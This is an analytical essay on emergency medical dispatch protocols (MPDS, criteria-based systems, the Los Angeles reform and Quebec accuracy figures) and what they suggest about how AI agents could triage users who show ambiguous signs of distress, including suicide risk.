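# Emergency dispatch protocols as models for how AI agents triage ambiguous distress

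## How emergency calls are triaged, and what an AI agent shares with a call-taker

In emergency medical dispatch, a call-taker decides over the telephone whether someone needs an ambulance and how fast it should come. The call-taker answers an emergency number (911 in the United States, 112 in much of Europe), questions the caller and sets a priority. Dispatch centers have used written protocols since the late 1970s. Because an ambulance crew usually sees the patient soon afterwards, researchers can check how often the call-taker's priority was right.

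AI agents now face a similar decision. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on text that can hold a conversation) that can also act, for example by alerting a person. Many people in distress write to such systems. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

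### One call, from the first ring to the review

Suppose a woman calls 911 because her father has sat down on the kitchen floor and is not making sense. The National Emergency Number Association, a US professional body, has a standard that a center must answer 90% of its calls within 15 seconds and should answer 95% within 20 (reprinted in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*). The person who answers may not be the one who assesses the patient. *Implementing a nationwide criteria-based emergency medical dispatch system* (Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues, 2013) describes how a police or fire operator in Denmark answers the 112 call, finds out where the caller is, and transfers medical cases to a center staffed by nurses, paramedics and doctors.

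Call-takers ask for the location early because an address alone is enough to send someone if the line goes dead. The telephone network supplies some location information. A US rule in the Federal Register (2015) required mobile carriers to provide either a usable address or a position within 50 meters for 40% of wireless 911 calls within two years and 80% within six. The rule still leaves many calls without an accurate location, and Dare County, NC, tells residents that staff will always ask for the address. The US National 911 Program warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a phone without active service sends the center no location, and that staff cannot call it back.

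The call-taker then asks what is wrong and picks a chief complaint, the problem category that determines which questions follow. The father on the kitchen floor could go under stroke, falls, diabetic problems or simply "sick person", depending perhaps on the daughter's first sentence. Her answers to the follow-up questions determine the call's priority. In many centers, this is a short code matched to a particular response under local rules.

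Crews can be sent before the call-taker has finished asking questions. Madison County, NC, tells callers that the call-taker types the details into a computer system and sends the call on while still talking. In other centers, a separate dispatcher handles the crews. Andersen and colleagues found that the medical center took a median of 2 minutes 34 seconds to activate an ambulance after registering a call, and 1 minute 34 seconds when the patient was unconscious and not breathing normally. Meanwhile, the call-taker can stay on the line and tell the caller what to do, including how to perform resuscitation step by step.

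Some centers also review past calls. King County EMS, the ambulance authority for the area around Seattle, counts "oversends", where an advanced paramedic unit was sent but not needed, and "undersends", where one was needed but not sent.

### Scripts and criteria

Dispatch protocols come in two main families. In priority dispatch, the call-taker reads scripted questions, and the answers determine a code. The main example is the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), which the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED) now maintains. Its creator, Jeff Clawson, had been an ambulance technician and dispatcher in Utah before medical school. He saw the need for such a system in the mid-1970s, according to Erich (2019), in *EMS Hall of Fame*. In 1978, as medical consultant to the Salt Lake City Fire Department, Clawson wrote 29 protocols containing key questions, instructions for the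 caller and response codes, according to the IAED's *BABY STEPS*. The city launched the system in September 1979, but Clawson (2016), in *SIGNIFICANT SUCCESS*, recalls "haphazard" compliance until a new fire chief insisted on consistent use. Barrus and Murray (2026), in *The Dispatch Labs*, count 4,333 agencies now using the IAED's protocols, though that figure comes from the organization itself and includes its fire, police and nurse-triage products.

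Criteria-based dispatch gives the call-taker more freedom. A trained person questions the caller freely and matches the answers to listed criteria. According to King County EMS's *Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Program*, King County reviewed the protocols on the market, decided not to buy one, wrote the original guidelines in 1989 and put them into service in 1990. The Danish version has 37 symptom groups, each with five levels of urgency, and it suggests supplementary questions without dictating them. This freedom allows the wording of questions to vary. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* reports that some dispatchers asked whether the patient was breathing and others whether the patient was breathing *normally*. A patient in cardiac arrest may still show some abnormal breathing, so a truthful "yes" to the first question would hide the arrest.

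The split is less clean in practice. Quebec, for example, uses the MPDS questions and codes but assigns its own priorities to them. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* notes that France belongs to neither family and has a physician-led system.

### Ambiguous distress

Neither family has much trouble with a caller who says that a man has collapsed and is not breathing. Ambiguous distress is harder to triage, because the signs suggest that a person may be in danger but do not by themselves show whether the person is, how serious the danger is, or how soon harm could come.

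The father on the kitchen floor may be having a stroke, or he may have a fever or low blood sugar, or he may be drunk. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review (Bohm and Kurland, 2018), cites a study of hospital-confirmed strokes in which more than one in ten patients had entered the system as a "sick person" and another one in ten as a fall.

Sometimes a call connects and nobody speaks. The phone may have dialed from a pocket, or the caller may be too ill to talk or afraid that someone in the room will hear. Some countries have procedures for this, such as Britain's Silent Solution, a keypad check for people who cannot speak.

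In the third example, a user who has spent a week writing to an AI agent about a lost job asks for help with a letter "for my sister to have, just in case". The letter could be an ordinary precaution before a trip or a goodbye. OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), makes the general point that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress.

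The listener can do more about the ambiguity in some cases than in others. More questions will probably narrow down the father's condition, but ordinary questioning fails at once on the silent line. The user with the letter can answer but may not want to, and may deny a real danger.

### Scoring a triage decision

Measuring how well anyone handles such cases requires a reference standard, which is a later judgment to compare the decision with. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025), a study of the region around Quebec City, used the paramedics' decision on scene about whether the patient needed urgent transport. Studies of stroke calls tend to use the hospital diagnosis. No reference standard is perfect. For example, a patient who was in danger during the call but better by the time the crew arrived may count as a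 false alarm.

Here are 100 invented calls. The columns give the reference standard's verdict and the rows give the call-taker's.

| | True emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked urgent | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Ranked non-urgent | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are true emergencies, here 20%. The columns give two measures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that got an urgent priority, 18 of 20, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that got a non-urgent priority, 48 of 80, or 60%.

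Overtriage and undertriage rates use the row totals as denominators. Of the 50 calls ranked urgent, 32 proved not to be, so overtriage is 64%. Of the 50 ranked non-urgent, 2 proved urgent, so undertriage is 4%. The miss rate for the same two patients is 10%, because it is a share of the 20 calls that proved urgent, so a center could make its record look better by reporting only undertriage.

Published studies do not all define overtriage and undertriage the same way, so anyone comparing two dispatch studies has to check the denominators first. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) defines overtriage along the row, as the share of lights-and-siren dispatches that the ambulance crew later scored as less serious. Nicoletta and colleagues print formulas that run down the columns, which would change the overtriage in the table from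 64% to 40% and the undertriage from 4% to 10%, but the rates they report fit the row version.

The base rate matters most when a method moves from one setting to another, because overtriage can change enormously even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose 150 of 100,000 chatbot users are in danger, which generously treats OpenAI's 0.15% as a true base rate. A system with the accuracy in the table would correctly flag 135 of them, but it would also flag 39,940 people who were in no danger, an overtriage rate of 99.7%. For even half of its alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to be nearly 99.9%. OpenAI's post makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

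### The call-taker's position and the agent's

Neither a call-taker nor an AI agent can see the person, and both depend on the words of someone who may be frightened, confused or evasive. Both must reply within seconds, and the person may come to harm before a long interview is finished.

For both call-takers and AI agents, missing an emergency can result in a death, while a false alarm usually does much less harm. Bohm and Kurland observe that dispatch systems lean towards overtriage for this reason, but add that it uses up resources and puts ambulance staff at greater risk of injury. An agent's false alarms can also worry a friend needlessly and expose something private, and they may teach a user to stop confiding.

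An AI agent and a call-taker differ in other ways, starting with location. Carriers do not attach a dispatchable address to chat messages, and a user may decline to give one. The agent would need to know the user's town to reach the right 911 center, because centers can seldom transfer a call to another city or state, according to the National 911 Program. The agent's developer would also need the legal authority to contact 911 on the user's behalf.

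ChatGPT's closest equivalent to sending an ambulance is a text message to someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate one other adult, who must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they confirm the concern, the contact receives a brief notice that suggests checking in and includes no transcript. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. The Danish centers' median was 2 minutes 34 seconds, though the comparison is imperfect because a friend's visit and an ambulance do different jobs. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT cannot notify anyone unless the user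 has already set up a contact, and that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations.

I think the most easily overlooked difference is that a 911 caller has decided to call. Someone has already judged that something is wrong, which filters the cases before they reach the call-taker. This filtering is a large part of why a dispatch center can have a base rate near 20% (paramedics in the Quebec study judged about a fifth of the patients unstable or potentially so) and a chatbot cannot. The decision to call also means that the caller generally wants help to come. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of Sophie Rottenberg, who shared suicidal thoughts with the chatbot over several months but did not disclose them to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted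 it. She died in February 2025, at 29. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends suicide needs a connection to a trained human who can get them to care, which these tools do not provide.

The two jobs also differ in volume. Ambulance crews in the Quebec region go out to about 70,000 calls a year. NPR applied OpenAI's 0.15% to a reported 900 million users and got over 1.35 million people a week, roughly the number of calls those crews would handle in nineteen years. An agent can reply to all of these people at once, but a small team of human reviewers cannot read all of their conversations, so any triage that passes conversations to a person has to be very selective.

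Memory may be the agent's one advantage over a call-taker. A call-taker often knows only what the caller says in the next two minutes, while an agent can have weeks of messages. OpenAI now has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. Such a note changes how a system assesses the user with the letter for a sister. Errors in the notes also carry over, and in OpenAI's own evaluations the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality.

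Researchers have tested emergency dispatch as a complete system, with an address, emergency vehicles to send and a caller who wanted help. It is unclear which parts of that system would still work for an AI agent that lacks these.

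## Scripted questions and priority codes

MPDS produces short codes, such as 10-C-3, from a script that began as a card file. Around the time Los Angeles hired Clawson in 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Fire Dept. Begins Overhaul of Medical Emergency System* described 32 complaints in alphabetical order, from "abdominal pain" to "unknown problem (man down)". The system had been fully scripted since 1983, according to the IAED Journal's *Telephone CPR & the MPDS*. Call-takers now usually read the script from a screen.

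### From the opening question to the code

The call-taker starts every call by asking what has happened, how old the patient is, and whether the patient is conscious and breathing, according to EMRA, a US association of emergency medicine residents. These entry questions come first because some patients cannot wait for the rest. A patient in suspected cardiac arrest who is not breathing gets the code 9-E-1, near the top of the scale. The script also has "send points", where the call-taker can send an ambulance before finishing the questions. In its sales sheet for MPDS version 13.2, the vendor Priority Dispatch (2019) listed an earlier send point for unconscious patients with abnormal breathing.

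The call-taker then picks one of about 33 chief complaints. This can be hard even when the caller talks freely. In one British call, a parent said their daughter had collapsed in the kitchen, her eyes had glazed over, and she could put no weight on her right leg. The daughter had sprained her ankle, but from this description the call-taker could have filed the call under fainting, injury or "sick person".

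The code's opening number is the complaint, so 10 is chest pain and 17 is a fall. Answers to the key questions for that complaint fill in the rest. The letter runs from A (Alpha) to E (Echo) and is usually described as severity, but it combines a judgment about how skilled the crew should be with a judgment about how fast it should come. These are the generic MPDS recommendations, which local agencies can change:

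| Level | Crew | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Basic life support | Normal |
| Bravo | Basic life support | Lights and siren |
| Charlie | Advanced life support | Normal |
| Delta | Advanced life support | Lights and siren |
| Echo | Advanced life support, plus other responders such as firefighters | Lights and siren |

A Bravo patient therefore gets a faster ambulance than a Charlie patient, though Charlie ranks higher. The last number gives more detail about the condition, and some codes add a suffix. For example, 12-D-3-E means a seizure with irregular breathing in someone with a history of epilepsy.

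Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, work through the chest pain codes. A 50-year-old man with chest pain, normal breathing and no other symptoms is coded 10-C-3, because heart disease is a real possibility at 35 or over. He needs an advanced crew to check his heart reasonably soon, and the generic response is one ambulance with such a crew, sent without lights and siren.

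Now suppose his wife adds that he is clammy. A heart attack becomes more likely, his code changes to one in the 10-D group, and the ambulance comes with lights and siren. The same would happen if he were not alert, were changing color, could not speak between breaths, or had a history of heart attack or angina. A single "yes" is enough, so the call-taker does not have to weigh it against the reassuring answers. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it also means that ambulances will rush to many clammy people who have indigestion.

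The fall codes show a smaller change. Scott and colleagues describe an 82-year-old woman who may have broken her hip in a ground-level fall but is awake, alert and not bleeding. An injury at least six hours old, with no danger signs, is coded 17-A-3. If she has been on the floor for one to two hours, the code is 17-A-3K, and beyond two hours it is 17-A-3M. A long time on a hard floor raises the risk of compartment syndrome, in which pressure inside a muscle cuts off its blood supply. All three codes are Alpha, so a longer time on the floor brings the ambulance sooner only if someone has decided locally that 3M should get a quicker response than 3K.

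### Separate tables for the code and the response

MPDS separates the description of the patient from the decision about what to send, which lets Quebec attach its own priorities to the standard codes.

On Quebec's scale, crews always use lights and siren on P0 and P1 calls, decide based on traffic on P3 calls, and may not use them on P4 and P7 calls. (The missing numbers are mostly for transfers between hospitals.) In June 2023 a provincial committee moved 102 codes to a higher priority and 24 to a lower one, without having to rewrite any of the questions. Nicoletta and colleagues found that this affected 6,263 calls in their 2023 data, or 16% of the total.

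An agency can also base its local response table on its own results. A fire department wrote in the IAED Journal that it had reviewed its Bravo calls in 1997 and found that fewer than 0.1% ended with a patient in a worse state than "Alive/Stable". In January 1998 it stopped using lights and siren on any Bravo call.

The split makes the system harder to evaluate. Nicoletta and colleagues counted Charlie, Delta and Echo together as urgent in assessing the standard MPDS levels. Scott and colleagues, who work for the organization that maintains MPDS, object that a Charlie call normally gets no siren, so the overtriage figure includes ambulances driving at normal speed to stable patients. Their objection to the grouping is reasonable, but overtriage on Quebec's own scale was still about two thirds after Nicoletta and colleagues excluded the ambiguous P3 calls.

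Their other, more fundamental objection is that a dispatch was not a mistake just because the patient turned out to be stable. A man of 50 with chest pain needs a heart check whether or not the crew finds anything. On this view, a code describes the risk given what the caller said and does not predict what the crew will find. That seems right for a single call. But if a code's patients almost never prove to be ill across thousands of calls, the code is set too high, and the only way to find that out is to look at outcomes. The fire department's review of its Bravo calls used outcomes this way.

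### Criteria in place of a script

According to the medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network, call-takers using the original King County version of criteria-based dispatch decide whether the patient needs basic or advanced care, and then whether the need is urgent.

*Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues, 2024) describes the Norwegian version, which has a start page and 39 cards, each for a group of symptoms. The call-taker, a specially trained nurse or paramedic, chooses a card and reads down from the most acute criterion until one fits. That criterion sets the priority as red, yellow or green. The father on the kitchen floor would probably go under card 27, for altered consciousness and paralysis. Its stroke criteria include sudden trouble speaking and weakness on one side, as well as vaguer signs such as growing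 confusion or drowsiness.

Both families therefore assign priorities using a list of conditions. In MPDS, the people who wrote the script decide which condition the caller's words match, while in Norway the nurse or paramedic on the line decides.

Centers rarely run two protocols side by side, so it is hard to test directly which works better. In *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, Torlén, Kurland and colleagues (2017) used simulated calls in Stockholm instead. People trained to play patients phoned each of 53 working call-takers with 26 scenarios based on real recordings. Each call-taker handled 13 calls with each protocol, in random order. A panel of eight experts had already agreed on the right priority for every scenario.

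The two protocols, neither of them MPDS, were the Medical Index and RETTS-A. The Medical Index, which most of Sweden had used since 1997, is criteria-based and has three priority levels. RETTS-A was a prototype with four levels, adapted from a hospital triage scale. With RETTS-A, the call-taker had to assess the patient's vital signs before asking about symptoms, and the more urgent of the two results became the priority.

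| | Medical Index | RETTS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priority | 55% | 48% |
| Sensitivity for the top level | 82.6% | 54.0% |
| Ranked too high (share of all calls) | 37.9% | 28.6% |
| Ranked too low (share of all calls) | 6.3% | 23.4% |

A scale with four levels gives more chances to be wrong than a scale with three, which complicates the comparison. The older protocol looks better, and much safer, when the levels are left as they are. But when Torlén and colleagues merged the top two RETTS-A levels, RETTS-A's accuracy rose to 66%, against 55% for the Medical Index, and its sensitivity for the new top level was 78.9%. Which protocol is better therefore depends on whether it matters that a call-taker ranked a "red" patient "orange". Torlén and colleagues think it does, and they criticize an earlier Swedish study for merging levels that differ in how soon the patient needs help.

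The comparison also favored the older protocol, the Medical Index, because the call-takers already used it at work, whereas they had prepared for RETTS-A with reading material and a 30-minute briefing. I would not conclude much from the study about which design is better, and it cannot show whether scripts work better than criteria. It does show that experienced call-takers using a protocol, with actors playing the callers consistently, agreed with the experts only about half the time.

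### Where questioning breaks

A protocol needs answers that fit its categories, and callers often do not have them. *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance* (Booker, Shaw and colleagues, 2018) examined recordings of 48 calls to a British ambulance service that used MPDS. The study used conversation analysis, which tracks exact wording, pauses and overlaps to see how each speaker responds to the last. All 48 callers got an ambulance for a problem that a family doctor or similar service could probably have handled.

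In 31 of the calls, the caller was not the patient. A carer who had found someone on the floor answered that she was "not too sure" how far the person had fallen or what had caused it. Other callers had a problem that was new to them and that they couldn't name, so they recounted their morning and mentioned the important symptom partway through.

Either/or questions caused particular trouble. One call-taker asked a relative whether the patient had fainted or nearly fainted. The patient said she had been feeling weak and dizzy, which matched neither option. The call-taker repeated that she needed to confirm one or the other, and the relative said no, paused, and added that the patient had been close. The call-taker then asked, "has she nearly fainted?" The relative said "well yes", and the call-taker said help was on its way.

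The final answer in that call reflected pressure as much as the patient's condition. A reviewer looking only at the code would see a near-faint and a correct response to it. Booker and colleagues picked calls that had already led to an unnecessary ambulance, so their sample cannot show how often this happens, or how often the same pressure produces a "no" in a real emergency.

Call-takers also ask for information the caller has already given. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, obtained Salt Lake City police calls, including one in which the caller said twice that a suspect had run away and was asked minutes later how the suspect had left. The dispatch center had proposed 200 changes to the software and had already removed a question about how a shoplifter had traveled to the store.

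Yet fixed wording helps when the problem is clear and time is short. Ambulance call-takers interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* generally liked MPDS for cardiac arrest calls. One found those calls the easiest "because that's when the protocol actually works". Another liked that callers didn't have to be lucky enough to reach someone with medical knowledge. But a badly worded line can cause misunderstandings on call after call. One MPDS prompt told callers to send someone for a defibrillator if there was one and to report back when they had it. It combined three clauses without asking whether there was a defibrillator, and callers misunderstood it.

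Jamtli and colleagues interviewed 15 call-takers at the Oslo center, who are trained and free to choose their questions, about stroke calls. The call-takers found a drooping face or a weak arm easy to recognize, but dizziness, confusion and odd behavior hard to tell from less urgent illness, and many said the protocol helped little with these. Many also followed it to the letter and sent ambulances they judged unnecessary, which several said clearly increased overtriage.

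Their reasons were more about avoiding blame than about medicine. One interviewee called the protocol a "lifeline" because it protected staff who followed it from criticism. Another quoted a supervisor as saying, "you don't get any credit for not dispatching an ambulance." These are the impressions of 15 people at one busy center, and the interviews did not measure overtriage. Still, the interviews suggest that giving call-takers discretion achieves little if they expect to be punished for using it.

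However, the call-takers said that pressure to answer the next call made them skip questions about medical history and medication. In an earlier study of strokes that the same center had failed to identify, the median assessment lasted 55 seconds.

### Los Angeles replaces its script

Los Angeles has had both kinds of failure. In December 1987, 42-year-old Ziporah Lam went into cardiac arrest in the Chatsworth district. Her family had to call the fire department three times because dispatchers dismissed their complaints. Investigators later concluded that the dispatchers had failed to ask proper questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAFD launches overhaul of procedures for handling 911 calls* (2014). The department had no protocol, or at least none that required dispatchers to ask questions before refusing help. It adopted Clawson's scripts as a result.

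More than two decades later, the department found problems with the scripts themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *LAFD dispatchers waste time getting 911 callers to start CPR* (2012) reported that in the department's internal study of 166 cardiac arrest calls, chest compressions began in only 31%, after an average of 4 minutes 12 seconds. Brain damage can start after four minutes without a heartbeat, and the department's medical director, Marc Eckstein, wanted dispatchers to start the process within 90 seconds.

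In one of those calls, a dispatcher asked five times about a man's breathing. The caller first said he was breathing, then that he was taking short breaths, then that he was not breathing normally. "So either he's breathing or he's not," the dispatcher replied. The caller said the man was turning pale and cold. When the caller eventually asked whether paramedics were on their way, they were not, because the dispatcher was still collecting answers.

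The department's report blamed both the dispatcher and the protocol. It said the dispatcher had been too hesitant and had enough information to recognize the problem sooner. It also recommended cutting questions. The software would not let dispatchers move on until they had entered an answer to each one. The caller had already said that the breathing was not *normal*, but the dispatcher then went back to the cruder question of whether there was any breathing at all.

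Los Angeles switched to a shorter protocol of its own on December 1, 2014. *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Sanko, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes the main changes. Dispatchers ask fewer questions at the start and do not repeat those the caller has already answered. They tell the caller early that help is coming. They also treat a vague answer about consciousness or breathing as a possible sign of cardiac arrest, instead of pressing for a clear one as the dispatcher in the call above did.

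Researchers listened to recordings of 597 cardiac arrest calls from the first three months of 2014 and of 2015. The share of patients who got chest compressions with a dispatcher's help rose from 43% to 57%, according to *Implementation of the Los Angeles Tiered Dispatch System* (2020). Sanko and colleagues give the times for callers who spoke English well, as geometric means:

| Time from the start of the call | MPDS | New protocol |
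|---|---|---|
| Ambulance or fire crew sent | 75 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Dispatcher recognizes cardiac arrest | 107 seconds | 73 seconds |
| First chest compression | 224 seconds | 175 seconds |

Even the improved time to the first compression is almost three minutes. Callers with limited English seem to have gained the most. Their dispatchers got compressions started in 7 of 26 cases under MPDS and 22 of 35 under the new protocol. The numbers are small, and survival in this group did not change (3 of 26 patients under MPDS and 4 of 35 under the new protocol).

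In *Effect of new 9-1-1 system on efficiency of initial resource assignment*, Sanko, Lane and Eckstein (2019) examined 563,188 incidents and found fewer wrong priorities with a shorter interview. Among calls that initially got only a basic crew, the share that proved critical fell from 0.20% to 0.12%, mostly because dispatchers caught more cardiac arrests. Overtriage fell from 44% to 33%. A center can always reduce its misses by sending more advanced crews, so a fall in both figures is a better sign than a fall in either one alone.

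This is the strongest evidence in the dispatch studies covered here that a shorter script can beat a longer one, but it is a before-and-after comparison in one city. Eckstein oversaw the reform and helped write the studies. The dispatchers were firefighters with field experience, which may have made it safer to give them fewer questions. They also knew that the press and politicians were watching. The new protocol made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from asking fewer questions and how much from the new rule about vague answers.

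Clawson's reply, made to the *Los Angeles Times* before the switch, was that dispatchers caused the delays by not following the script. That could be true of some calls, including the one with the five questions about breathing. The later studies cannot rule it out, since they report that the dispatchers held MPDS accreditation but not how closely they kept to the wording. But a script that accredited staff still struggle to follow after 25 years has a practical defect, even if it works when followed exactly. The dispute was also commercial. The Los Angeles Times' *LAFD contractor’s letter on dispatch scripts* reported that Clawson threatened to cut off the department's access after the city decided to build a replacement.

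More generally, MPDS's defenders respond to unfavorable studies by arguing that researchers should judge each code separately, not whole levels. They made this argument in 2010, in response to a study of over 65,000 cases described in the IAED Journal's *Blast From the Past*, and again in the letter about Quebec. It does not address the Los Angeles results on cardiac arrest, where the complaint was about how long it took to reach any code.

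### What an agent could copy

An AI agent could follow the same order of questioning as dispatchers, asking a few questions about immediate danger before anything else. Dispatchers ask whether the patient is conscious and breathing. For the user who wants a letter "for my sister to have, just in case", the agent might ask whether the user is in danger now, whether anything has already happened, and whether someone is nearby. The rest of the conversation can wait for those answers, and the agent should not ask for any that the user has already given.

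The Los Angeles rule about vague answers needs more care when applied to AI agents. It suits cardiac arrest, where a wrong guess does little harm compared with a minute's delay. But so few of an agent's users are in danger that alerting someone after every evasive reply would overwhelm its human reviewers with false alarms. The agent could respond to a vague answer by asking one more plain question, and leave the matter open rather than treat the answer as a "no".

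Fixed wording is worth having for perhaps two or three questions. A language model normally words each question afresh, so two users in the same situation may get questions that differ in meaning, as "breathing" and "breathing normally" do. The developer could write the critical questions in advance and let the model word the rest. Each critical question should ask one thing and allow "I don't know" as an answer. Given what happened with "faint or nearly faint", the developer also needs to test the questions with real users before settling on the wording.

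The code may be the most useful part to borrow. An agent that records "urgent, because the user said goodbye and then would not say whether they were safe" gives a reviewer a reason to check against the conversation, which "urgent" alone does not. If the developer keeps the response for each level in a separate table, as Quebec does, a clinical team can change it without changing the questions. The record should also have room for facts that count against the chosen level. Otherwise an agent could stop at the first criterion that justifies an alarm, as the Oslo call-takers described.

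## How often dispatch triage is right

Dispatch centers catch most emergencies, but they also rank many other calls as urgent. In studies from Canada, Finland, Switzerland and Australia, call-takers ranked 85% to 95% of true emergencies as urgent. In the same studies, 69% to 94% of the patients ranked as urgent turned out not to have an emergency.

The research behind such figures is weaker than the number of centers would suggest. Bohm and Kurland searched for studies of dispatch accuracy published from 2012 to mid-2017 and found 18 usable ones. They rated the evidence as low or very low overall on GRADE, a standard scale for the quality of medical evidence. Only one study, of stroke calls in Iran, was rated moderate. Most of the others relied on old records, and the studies differed too much for their results to be averaged.

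| What the call-taker had to identify | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 65.9% to 93.0% | 32.3% to 99.6% |
| Stroke | 53.3% to 86.4% | 26.6% to 98.6% |
| Urgent cases of any kind | 78.0% to 93.3% | 15.4% to 83.8% |

The specificity figures vary widely partly because the studies differ in which calls they count as non-emergencies. A specificity of 99% for cardiac arrest is easy to reach if the sample includes thousands of calls about sprained ankles, and much harder if it includes only calls that sounded like an arrest.

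Even sensitivity depends on how researchers define recognition. *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 16 sets of results covering 6,955 patients and found a median sensitivity of 73.9%, with a range from 14.1% to 96.9%. Some researchers counted an arrest as recognized if the call-taker entered the right code, others if certain words came up on the recording, and one group if the center sent two ambulances. The lowest sensitivity came from an Italian center with no protocol, but a Swedish study of MPDS calls found only 20%.

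### The Quebec figures

Nicoletta and colleagues offer a much larger sample and a single definition. They compared the priority of 96,099 dispatches, from the same five months of 2021, 2022 and 2023, with the paramedics' decision on scene. A patient counted as a true emergency if the crew judged them unstable or potentially unstable and so chose urgent or immediate transport. These are the counts for Quebec's own priorities, with P0, P1 and P3 as urgent:

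| | Unstable or potentially so | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked urgent | 18,405 | 57,484 | 75,889 |
| Ranked non-urgent | 1,082 | 19,128 | 20,210 |
| Total | 19,487 | 76,612 | 96,099 |

Sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity was 25.0%. Overtriage was 75.7% of the calls ranked urgent, and undertriage was 5.4% of the calls not ranked urgent. The share of calls ranked urgent is 61.8% in the abstract but 79.0% when calculated from the counts.

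With the standard MPDS levels instead of Quebec's, sensitivity would have been 90.0%, specificity 32.6%, overtriage 74.7% and undertriage 7.2%. Quebec's version therefore identified roughly 870 more unstable patients and produced about 5,800 more false alarms.

The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 39.1% for Quebec's priorities. This low figure means little, because a center that ranked every call non-urgent would score 79.7% and miss every emergency.

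The true overtriage rate is probably higher than these figures, because the study excluded 30,971 calls that were cancelled or ended with the patient refusing transport. Many of those people were presumably fine.

A good part of the system's sensitivity comes from treating every call under some complaints as urgent. For nine of the larger complaints, including chest pain, breathing difficulty, stroke and unconsciousness, the system classed every call as urgent whatever the caller answered next. These complaints made up 40% of the calls and 62% of the emergencies. Among the remaining 57,631 calls, where the answers could change the classification, sensitivity drops to 85% and specificity rises to 38%.

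Call-takers did worse with vague complaints. The father on the kitchen floor might well be classed as "sick person", a group of 14,322 calls. Call-takers ranked 429 of the group's 1,375 emergencies non-urgent, a miss rate of 31%. The group's undertriage rate is only 6%, because the denominator also includes thousands of people with minor illnesses. By contrast, the paper lists overdose among the complaints with the highest undertriage, at 11%, but that is 2 calls out of 18. Call-takers missed only 2 of the 647 overdose emergencies.

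The 3,441 psychiatric calls are the most relevant group for an agent that talks with distressed people. Call-takers ranked 2,429 of them urgent under Quebec's priorities, and crews judged only 191 of those patients unstable or potentially so, an overtriage rate of 92%. But the crews used physical criteria, such as blood pressure, pulse, breathing, bleeding, chest pain, consciousness and confusion, which did not include suicidal intent. Someone who was close to suicide when they called but had a normal pulse when the ambulance arrived could therefore count as a false alarm. The 92% rate shows that psychiatric callers are seldom physically unstable, but we can infer very little from it about how many were in danger.

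### Was a stable patient a false alarm?

Scott and colleagues, from the organization behind MPDS, made a broader version of this complaint, that a patient can be at risk during the call and stable by the time the crew arrives. In *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?*, Scott and Clawson (2026) add the case of a patient who is "not alert" during the call but fully alert when paramedics arrive. They call the dispatcher's finding a "snapshot in time".

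Some correct triage decisions will look wrong when compared with a reference standard taken twenty minutes later, and the Quebec data cannot show how many. As Nicoletta and colleagues point out, some patients also get worse while they wait and then look like cases that triage missed.

The example of a patient with chest pain and no other symptoms is weaker. The Quebec criteria list chest pain in anyone over 35 as a reason for faster transport, so a patient who was still in pain when the crew arrived should have counted as a true emergency. But crews judged 70% of the 11,183 chest pain patients stable.

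If the codes measure risk, then patients with higher priorities should prove to be ill more often. Broadly, they do:

| Quebec priority | Share unstable or potentially so |
|---|---|
| P0 | 49% |
| P1 | 32.5% |
| P3 | 14.0% |
| P4 | 6.3% |
| P7 | 4.7% |

Back pain is an exception to this pattern. Only 5.4% of the back pain patients ranked urgent proved unstable, a lower share than at P4, a non-urgent level. Ranking them above P4 patients makes sense only if the few emergencies among them are unusually deadly (a torn aorta, for example, can begin as back pain). Otherwise, these calls are overtriaged even by the standard of risk that MPDS's defenders prefer.

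Their other objection is that the study lumped unlike levels together as "urgent". If P3 is counted as non-urgent for the same calls and patients, sensitivity for Quebec's priorities falls from 94% to 68% and specificity rises from 25% to 66%.

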